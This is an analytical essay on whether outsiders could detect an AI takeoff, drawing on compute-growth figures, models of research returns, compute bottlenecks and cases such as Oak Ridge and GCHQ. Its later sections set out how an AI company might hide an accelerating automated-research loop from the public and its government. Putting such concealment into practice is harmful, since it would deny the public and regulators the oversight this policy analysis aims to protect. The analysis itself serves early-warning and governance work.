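The first premise holds up well for the chip production loop, since more chips require more plants to make them and more data centers to house them. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so a company cannot add much capacity cheaply. But $26 billion of that goes to servers and networking, and only $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. A company can therefore spend a huge amount replacing the chips in an existing building while doing little construction that outsiders could photograph.

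### Reading the boom

Observers looking for signs of a takeoff in construction would need to distinguish it from the boom already under way. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's directory covered 99 data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Including cooling and other overhead, they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.246 gigawatts. The size of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

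Forecasts of an ordinary boom already include very fast growth. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If the bank is counting the same four firms, that is over 50% more than in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. At Epoch AI's average cost, that would buy about 7 gigawatts, nearly half of what all 99 catalogued sites have now. Both figures are second-hand and describe intentions, but they give an idea of how large a surge would have to be to stand out.

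Investors do not seem to have treated the spending as a sign of takeoff. The biggest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results. Amazon, Google and Meta together had spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in; a year earlier, they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. Investors' reaction fits a worry about excessive investment, though they may be wrong about what the money is buying.

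In the earlier example of likelihood ratios, a spending surge accompanied 90% of takeoffs, but a surge well beyond the present boom could be fairly unlikely in a takeoff's first months. If companies already buy every chip and megawatt they can get, a sudden increase in demand for computing power would raise prices and lengthen waits before it led to more buildings. Outsiders may therefore learn little from construction early in a takeoff, when they most want to know whether one is happening.

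The speed of construction would be more informative than its volume. The largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. If data centers began to go up in a few months, or chip plants in one year instead of several, more money alone would be a poor explanation, since the present boom has plenty of money and has not produced such speeds. A full-stack explosion, in which robots do the building, should eventually speed up construction this much, and satellites could measure the change. The second premise is therefore plausible for the later stages of a hardware-driven takeoff, but it looks weak for the early stages, when people still build at the usual pace with larger budgets.

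### The same building with more research inside

From the outside, a data center that serves customers looks like one that runs research, and its operator can shift computing from one use to the other without changing the building. For example, the operator of a site with one gigawatt of IT power could raise the share of computing devoted to research from 20% to 60%, leaving the rest for customers.

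Research now gets 600 megawatts instead of 200. With chips like those at Abilene, that triples research computing, from about 250,000 H100-equivalents to 740,000. But the chips, cooling units, substation and peak demand are the same as before.

To get the same increase by building, a company that kept research at 20% would need three gigawatts instead of one. The additional two would cost about $76 billion. The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation, so outsiders would have more than a year to watch the construction.

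The switch cuts capacity for customers from 800 megawatts to 400, so users might notice slower service, tighter limits or higher prices. But if better software halves the computing that each request needs, the company can serve the same customers as before with 400 megawatts. A software loop would produce gains of this kind, so it could free the computing power it needs to continue.

This is limited, because a research share of 20% can rise at most fivefold and a share of 50% can only double. How much a company could gain without building therefore depends on how it divides its computing now, and there is little public evidence on that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training models. In 2024 a larger share had gone to research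 and development, most of it for experiments rather than final training runs. The same announcement gives no such split for the four other developers it covers.

OpenAI's research compute grew even as research's share of the total fell. The company's total capacity rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1,743,000 a year later. Half of the later figure is about 870,000, more than twice the company's entire capacity a year earlier. Year-end totals only roughly indicate how much compute a company used over the year, but the increase is too large for that to matter much.

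OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If research went from using half of it to using all of it, research computing would double, as it would in six months of ordinary growth at a constant share. Tripling it, as in the example, would take about nine and a half months of growth. A hidden switch to research therefore puts a company some months ahead on the existing trend, and the company can make it only once. The effect is small if progress needs many years' worth of additional computing. It matters more if AI systems can nearly do the research themselves, because the automated workforce could then suddenly double or triple at the decisive time.

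Some companies have more room to reallocate existing computing power. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing power, so Google could more than double DeepMind's capacity by taking it from cloud customers and other services. Outsiders would struggle to detect even that large a shift. The estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 was 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.0 million to 2.5 million, so its capacity could have grown 2.5-fold and stayed within the interval.

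Knowing whether a site trains models or runs them would not show whether it is used for automated AI research either. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no present plan to train models on them. This information came from people familiar with the project, and outsiders could not have learned it by observing the building. But automated researchers are also running models, so a site that can answer millions of users could run a large number of them without training anything there.

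### Oak Ridge

The United States built its main uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and people nearby could not have missed them. The government evicted the farming families on the land and built a new town that had about 75,000 people by 1945. One of the plants, K-25, was among the largest buildings in the world. Local people noticed that trains brought in huge quantities of material but hardly anything seemed to come out.

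Outsiders could see how large the plant was but could not work out what it was for, and neither could most of the employees. Operators at another plant, Y-12, kept needles on dials within set limits without knowing that they were separating uranium isotopes. Many learned what they had been making only when the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima.

The Soviet Union learned the project's purpose much earlier, through people rather than from the sight of the buildings. It had informants among the project's scientists, and one of its agents, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge as an Army radiation safety officer. The physicist Georgy Flyorov had become suspicious in 1942, when he noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

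The comparison with AI is imperfect. Oak Ridge had no commercial product, while a data center has an innocent explanation that is largely true. This makes a data center harder for outsiders to judge in one way, because people ask questions about a plant with no apparent purpose. But the wartime government could censor newspapers and restrict travel around the site, while today's builders publish accounts and answer to local regulators. Outsiders now get far more detail about the buildings, though much of the uncertainty about their use remains.

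### AI-designed chips

Outsiders can see only part of the chip technology loop. Companies such as Nvidia, and AI developers such as Google that design their own chips, do the design work on computers, where outsiders would see no more of it than of automated AI research. But the finished designs have to go through the same few suppliers of printing, memory and packaging as any others.

Existing plants can make chips with better designs, so an AI-technology explosion might greatly increase computing power before it led to much construction, which limits the first premise. Estimates based on cooling equipment could also miss the increase. If a new chip did three times as much computation per watt, an owner could refit the Abilene data center and go from about one million H100-equivalents to three million with the same fans outside. Epoch AI's estimate would be too low until analysts learned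 which chips the owner had installed.

Outsiders would probably learn of a jump in chip performance fairly soon if the chips were for sale, because sellers publish specifications and report revenue. If a developer kept the chips for its own use, outsiders would depend more on suppliers and on what the developer disclosed. In both cases, they can compare performance with an existing trend. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computing per watt at the record sites has improved by about 40% a year. The figure is rough because the largest site by computing is not always the largest by power, but a threefold improvement in one year would be far above that trend.

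The time to act on such a sign could be short. Davidson and colleagues estimated that plants need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. If each new chip did three times the work of an old one, about four months of production would match the total computing power of the existing stock. Outsiders could count the new chips as they left the factories, but might still disagree about whether people or AI had designed them.

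## Whether software progress can accelerate without new hardware

A company can get more research out of its existing chips by reducing the computation its AI needs. Suppose a data center runs 100 automated researchers, and better software cuts the computation each one needs by two-thirds every year. The same chips could run 300 researchers of the same ability after one year and 900 after two, with no change in the site's power draw. Without the better software, running 900 would require nine times as many chips and the electricity to power them.

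A threefold yearly gain is consistent with past estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell roughly two- to sixfold a year. Most such studies measure the computation needed to train a model, while the example depends on the computation needed to run one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) looked at both for language models. Training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months. The number of tokens a dollar buys had doubled about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Forethought chose a doubling time of six months for both, between the two estimates, which is a fourfold gain each year.

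A constant threefold gain per year is steady growth, which falls short of a takeoff. Progress accelerates only if the 300 researchers find the next threefold gain in less than a year. There are more of them than before, but their task is harder because some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, can be made only once.

Past gains also had help that a company with fixed chips would lack. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and global AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. More computing power also improves AI directly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software.

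### The returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, written r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, progress accelerates when r is above 1 because the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. Progress slows when r is below 1. At exactly 1 the two effects balance, and each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last.

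Chan and colleagues put this into an equation, where A is the efficiency of the software:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio r is λ divided by β. When r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in 2025 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with the growth in efficiency. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the other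 two ranges start at 0.73 and 0.38.

Ho and Whitfill had serious doubts about their own data. Paper counts leave out ideas that come from neighboring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. For efficiency, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate in each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Their equation comes from the study of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas a takeoff would multiply that number many times.

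They also estimated r using a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022, and got about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. They concluded that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical estimates of this kind.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would progress after full automation if r stayed at its central estimates and nothing else held research back. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would multiply the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's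 worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The last row of the table gives their case. The other rows use the same equation, starting point and β, but lower values of r.

| r | First doubling | Third | Fifth | Ninth | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months | 10.4 months | 24 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
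| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 2.6 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.4 years |

Each of the three values of r is compatible with at least some of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, so the data are consistent with anything from a gradual slowdown in software progress to explosive growth.

The calculation's value for λ, 1.40, looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, but in practice researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill thought the value unrealistic and hoped that the ratio r was more reliable than the separate estimates used to calculate it. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the error in λ matters much less than the uncertainty about r.

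Chan and colleagues list reasons why r could be lower or higher than the estimates. It could be lower on fixed chips because computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. It could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and treat a more capable researcher as merely equivalent to several ordinary ones.

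The value cannot stay above 1 forever. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence, because the best possible neural network may fall far below the best that the same computing power allows. Nine doublings amount to a roughly 500-fold gain, which is much smaller than the 12 factors of ten that Davidson and colleagues allow for software.

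### More researchers or better ones

The example of 100, 300 and 900 researchers holds their ability constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that consider only the number of researchers. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

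Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Efficiency alone isn't enough, because people still have to do the remaining tasks and can't keep up. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, however many copies the company ran. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Capability alone isn't enough either, because the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

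A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% figure is close to the roughly 50% chance that Davidson and colleagues gave, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both depend heavily on estimates of past efficiency gains, which differ by a factor of ten between sources.

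Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run automated researchers but omits the chips those researchers would use to train models and test ideas. The main objection to a software explosion concerns the omitted chips.

### Experiments need chips

Automated researchers might think of a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing them usually requires training models, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can train. Beyond some point, additional researchers would mostly wait for results.

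How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace testing. A careful researcher can design a better experiment or skip a hopeless one. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a standard economic formula. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. That limit would still allow the tenfold acceleration.

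Another common formula has no ceiling, but each additional researcher contributes less when computing stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing makes up about two-thirds of research effort. On that assumption, the relevant value of r is a third of the original estimate, so their range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to about 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would fade.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from companies' past behavior. This elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase the computing they use per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are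 substitutes, and plentiful AI labor could make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input holds back the other. At zero, they are used in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu fitted the data in two ways:

- The baseline version counts research computing in the ordinary way, as an amount of computation. The elasticity comes out at 2.58, so computing and researchers are strong substitutes.
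- The frontier version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If those models need ten times as much computing to train, so does each experiment. The elasticity comes out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that researchers and experiments are close to perfect complements.

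The two versions give opposite results because they use different prices for computing. In both, wages made up a falling share of research spending. The baseline version uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell steeply relative to wages, so companies appear to have replaced expensive researchers with cheap computing. The frontier version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so much. In that version, companies kept paying for experiments as they became more expensive, as they would if their researchers could not do without them.

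If the frontier version is right, a software explosion could happen on fixed chips only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that progress would explode even with a constant human staff. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. Under the baseline version, an explosion looks at least possible.

The data are too thin to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. A later estimate for the same company and year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that 90% of R&D computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which makes the ratio of research to training computing nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong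 ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed the same over time, but Whitfill and Wu warn that both results could be wrong if it changed a lot.

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar under several checks, and the frontier estimate does stay close to zero or below it. But pricing computing differently lowers the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the threshold of 1 below which thinking and computing are complements. The evidence that thinking can replace computing is therefore less secure than it appears from the original estimate.

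### Ways around the shortage

Developers already train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a large model will perform. If ideas that work in tests using a thousandth of the compute also reliably work at full scale, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-scale test would take.

In the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant thousandfold saving in compute per experiment doesn't change whether progress can accelerate, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller experiments, first at a thousandth of full size, then at a ten-thousandth, and so on. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better extrapolations, but note that small experiments may reveal little about what works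 at ever larger scales.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in particular domains, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase. Repeatedly improving the same model would also avoid some of the wait for training runs of three months or more. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model can be improved this way.

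More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need, and Forethought expects this to let progress accelerate even if the number of chips stays fixed. But if a company uses those efficiency gains to train a more ambitious model, an experiment near the new frontier takes up as much of its computing as before.

Some algorithms may not help much without additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. They illustrate this limit with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing power, better algorithms can raise capability to 100, but no further until the company gets more chips.

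### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable, a method that doesn't require knowing exactly how researchers and chips combine.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. In the past, efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so efficiency tripled when effort did. For the loop to sustain itself, 7 more points must therefore roughly triple research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% more research productivity for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15% to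 sustain the loop.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude, a gain of about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the speedup.

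This is decent evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way on average over that period. It is much weaker evidence about the next models, because 9% is an average and the benefit of each additional point appears to be rising. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, two members of Cunningham's group call the calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

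Software progress could also accelerate and then slow down. Suppose training consists of two steps that each take half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts because AI is likely to help most where it can easily check its results, as when it makes existing code run faster.

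### What would show from outside

The third premise, that a software loop needs little new construction, is true when the loop begins. Whether it stays true through a long acceleration depends on which side is right in the dispute over experiments.

If frontier-scale experiments are essential and thinking can't replace them, making progress ten times as fast would take at least ten times as many experiments in the same period. A company with one gigawatt of computing, half of it for research, could double its experiments by no longer serving customers and using all its computing for research. To run ten times as many, it would need four more gigawatts, which would cost about $150 billion at Epoch AI's average price. Better chips would reduce the construction needed, but the company would still have to order them.

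A long acceleration would need more chips, but outsiders could recognize it from chip purchases only if those outgrew the existing trend. At OpenAI's recent growth rate of fourfold a year, research computing increases tenfold in about 20 months even without such an acceleration. If the company stopped enlarging its training runs, the number of experiments would also grow tenfold in that time.

If small experiments and better reasoning are enough, the tenfold acceleration could happen entirely on existing chips and might leave no physical trace beyond the data centers already built. A company might still buy more chips, because better AI earns more money and makes each chip more valuable, but the acceleration wouldn't require these purchases, and they could come later. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without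 becoming much more useful elsewhere. A narrow acceleration would bring in less revenue to pay for new buildings.

With a ceiling like the one in Davidson's example, software would improve quickly on existing chips, then slow because too few experiments could be run. The company would have its strongest reason to order more chips at that point, so outsiders watching construction would get a real sign, but only after much of the jump in capability had happened.

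A company can already make large changes to how it does research inside its existing data centers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders learned this from the announcement of a new model.

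## Whether a company could keep accelerating progress from view

OpenAI chose to publish that figure. Outsiders could not have worked it out from the company's buildings or electricity use, since neither had to grow for the change to happen. Whether a company could keep a software loop hidden, as the argument's fourth premise claims, therefore depends on what the company discloses and what gets out in other ways.

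Outsiders may be unaware of a company's progress because nobody has asked about it, because the company discloses it late, or because the company deliberately conceals it. These causes call for different remedies, though people often call all three secrecy. Asking may be enough to reveal progress that nobody had asked about, and a reporting deadline would deal with late disclosure. If the company is deliberately concealing its progress, outsiders need a right to inspect or an insider willing to talk.

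*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report on internal deployment by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives some public examples of companies having advanced models before the public knew about them. An Anthropic employee told a journalist in 2023 that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This became public because a journalist asked. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and later disclosed this itself. None of the report's examples involves a company deliberately concealing an acceleration of its research.

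The faster a company is moving, the more a delay hides. Chan and colleagues calculate a case in which software progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. At the start, with a six-month delay, the company's software is less than three times as efficient as the version outsiders know about. By the seventeenth month, the same delay hides a roughly 50-fold difference. A company could therefore leave outsiders much further behind than they are now without changing its habits or intending to deceive anyone.

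### Why a company might keep its best systems

Companies had little reason to hide their best models in 2025, because their valuations depended on investors believing they had a technical edge. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article written soon after the launch of GPT-5, reports that most of the researchers interviewed thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it."

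In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), Caleb Parikh, who makes grants for AI safety work, makes much the same observation and adds that some founders like building in public and that a famous product makes it easier to hire. But he expects these reasons for openness to weaken once AI systems can do AI research. A company that can delegate its research to AI has less need to recruit, and its founders may change their minds if secrecy lets them move faster.

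The best systems may also become more valuable for a company's own research than as products to sell. Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labor an AI company has. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and suggest that it could gain far more from using its AI systems itself than from selling access to them. Serving customers also takes up chips that could be running AI researchers.

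Competition could then give companies a reason to be secretive. A company that sells its best system lets competitors use it too, and if the first company to reach AGI takes most of the market, a company that helps its competitors risks losing that market. Stix and colleagues think companies might stop sharing even information about their progress, partly to make the race less intense. Parikh makes a similar point, that rivals who learned of an intelligence explosion might redouble their efforts.

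Security is another motive for secrecy. A state that stole an AI system capable of automating research could quickly catch up if it had enough chips to run it. Parikh expects companies to respond with stricter security, which would tend to make them say less about what their systems can do.

A company might hide its progress from its government for fear of being slowed down or nationalized. Or the government might want the technology for national security and impose secrecy itself. Some officials would then know about the progress, but the public and foreign states would not. Even then, Parikh would be surprised if all the important decision-makers in the government were well informed.

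Fewer people might also need to know about the project. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company now needs a large staff of engineers and junior researchers to support them. Parikh thinks a very small team could eventually direct thousands of AI workers, leaving fewer people able to reveal the project just as it became more important.

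Safe Superintelligence already plans to release no products before it builds superintelligence. It describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep every earlier system internal, possibly including some that people would call AGI.

These arguments are about incentives and have little direct evidence behind them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap in what outsiders know about internal deployment. Parikh calls his essay a loosely argued opinion piece and concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning. Policy that rests on the fourth premise would need a considerably stronger conclusion, but this one is enough to make relying on companies' openness risky.

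### Money and customers

Developing AI takes a great deal of money, which is easier to raise in public, but Parikh argues that private investors have funded projects of the necessary size. He thinks an intelligence explosion could cost from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as his main case. Among privately funded projects, the Gorgon natural gas project cost $54 billion and the Channel Tunnel about $21 billion in today's money. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025.

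His examples show that private capital can reach this scale, but the Channel Tunnel was built openly, and its investors knew what they were paying for and could check on the digging. An AI company would find it much harder to raise $50 billion without saying what its best systems can do.

Parikh's other, stronger reply is that a company could keep selling less capable models, which are cheaper to run and need less protection, and spend the proceeds on research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $30 billion in April 2026, up from $1 billion at the end of 2024. Some of that revenue must cover costs other than research, but the total is well within Parikh's range. The company would still have to keep its customers, which becomes difficult if a competitor starts selling something better.

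Customers may also be a source of training data. If an AI system has to learn from millions of users, a company that withdraws its latest model loses that data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the need for real-world data will severely limit the speed of progress. Davidson replies in the Transformer article that AI research is a special case, because the relevant data is mostly examples of people doing AI research, which the companies building the models produce themselves.

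This answer works for the software loop but not for much else. A company's staff can show an AI system how to debug a training run, but not how a hospital or a law firm operates. A company that stopped releasing its latest models might therefore pull ahead in AI research while its systems improved more slowly at other work. That would resemble the narrow acceleration Cunningham and colleagues described.

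Outsiders who judge AI by the products they use would struggle to notice faster progress inside a company. Stephen McAleer, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that progress in chatbots was starting to top out while progress in automating AI research continued. He thought this phase might be harder to track from outside. He expected progress to become obvious to everyone once automated researchers began to automate the rest of the economy. If he is right, a company could conceal its progress early in a takeoff, but concealment would be much less likely later, when the company wants to use its systems in the wider world.

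### Staff who know

A secret becomes harder to keep as it grows more important and more people learn it. Parikh's reply about smaller teams applies only after AI has taken over much of the work. During the transition, the company still has most of its staff, who can see their own jobs changing.

Companies also reveal information by accident. On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, among close to 3,000 files in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model and called it "a step change" in performance. Days later, the company accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026).

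A company with strong reasons to protect its work had two accidents within a week, which counts against the idea that AI companies can control what outsiders learn. But one of the exposed files was a draft blog post written to announce the new model, and a company that meant to keep the model secret would not have written one. The accidents are therefore better evidence about companies that plan to disclose a model late than about companies that intend to conceal it.

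Even if the law protected employees from retaliation, the public might not believe a deliberate warning from one of them. Parikh doubts that claims such as "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research" would persuade people, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. He is somewhat more hopeful that a report of real harm caused by an AI system would persuade them.

Employees often make excited statements whether or not a takeoff is happening, so one more is weak evidence of a takeoff. A reply to the essay suggests that results of the model's own research, logs of it working without help, or a large volume of internal correspondence would be stronger evidence. Such documents would be rare without a takeoff and hard to fake in quantity. Parikh wrote afterward that he had become a bit more optimistic about whistleblowers being believed, and that people in a position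 to warn others should think beforehand about what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

In principle, an outsider could notice that a company has far more computing power for running AI than its customers could be using. Parikh thinks this would be very hard, because it requires knowing how much computing each model needs and how heavily customers use it. An employee could also settle the matter by revealing one figure alone, how much the company spends on running AI for its own research.

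### Competitors and foreign intelligence

If several companies have similarly capable models, the leader cannot hold back its best one for long without losing customers. Ozzie Gooen raised a version of this objection in the comments on Parikh's essay. He argued that cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, so competition lowers the value of being slightly ahead. He thought the evidence so far was against secrecy, and he doubted that progress would come in a sudden jump.

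Parikh replied that progress could be smooth inside a company but look abrupt to its customers. If the company keeps releasing models at the same intervals while its research accelerates, each release will be a bigger improvement than the last. These growing jumps could warn outsiders that research is accelerating, but only when the company releases a model.

Competition limits how long a company can hide a general level of capability. If the second-place company is six months behind and sells its best model, then in six months the public will have a system about as good as the leader's current one, whatever the leader does. The leader can still hide that it got there first and what it has built since. If progress accelerates, a six-month lead could also mean an ever larger difference in capability. The limit disappears if the second-place company also stops selling its best models. Parikh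 thinks that roughly three companies might attempt an intelligence explosion at the same time.

Competition can work against secrecy or in favor of it. It forces companies to release their best systems as long as they earn most by selling them, but gives them a reason to stay quiet if they come to earn more by using those systems for research. A reader of the Transformer article expected scarce computing power and rising research costs to leave fewer companies at the frontier, which would weaken the pressure to release. Gooen pointed out that if only one or two companies could make major breakthroughs, other countries would know which ones to worry about, and policing them would be easier.

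Foreign intelligence agencies are the outsiders most likely to penetrate a secret project. Parikh lists this as an objection because a government has less reason to impose secrecy if its main rival will find out anyway. But an agency that learns of a takeoff need not tell anyone else, and publishing the news could expose its source. The Soviet Union, for example, knew the purpose of Oak Ridge when most people working there did not.

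Espionage can therefore reveal a company's progress to a rival state while the public, investors and much of the home government remain unaware of it. This may even make the situation more dangerous, since the rival would be acting on partial information that it could not discuss openly. The chance that spies would find out is of little help for early warning in the ordinary sense.

### The secret at GCHQ

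The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ kept public-key cryptography, one of the most important ideas in modern computing, secret for more than two decades. Before its invention, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was not necessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers into primes, and Malcolm Williamson found another way for two people to agree on a key in 1974.

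Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed essentially the same method as Cocks. Their method became a foundation of secure communication on the internet, and they became famous. GCHQ said nothing publicly about its own work until December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died.

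GCHQ's role in the discovery stayed secret for 27 years after Ellis's result. But academics independently reached the same idea only about six years after Ellis, and Cocks's method about four years after Cocks. A company that hides an algorithmic improvement might likewise keep its discovery secret for a long time and still lose its lead when someone else has the same idea.

Secrecy was far easier for GCHQ than it would be for an AI company. A few mathematicians made the discoveries with little more than pen and paper. They worked for a secretive agency and could legally have been imprisoned for talking, and GCHQ had no customers or investors to impress. As far as outsiders know, it also made little use of the discoveries for years, so there was no new system that might have revealed them. To keep the loop going, an AI company in a takeoff would have to put its ideas to work at once on hundreds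 of thousands of chips.

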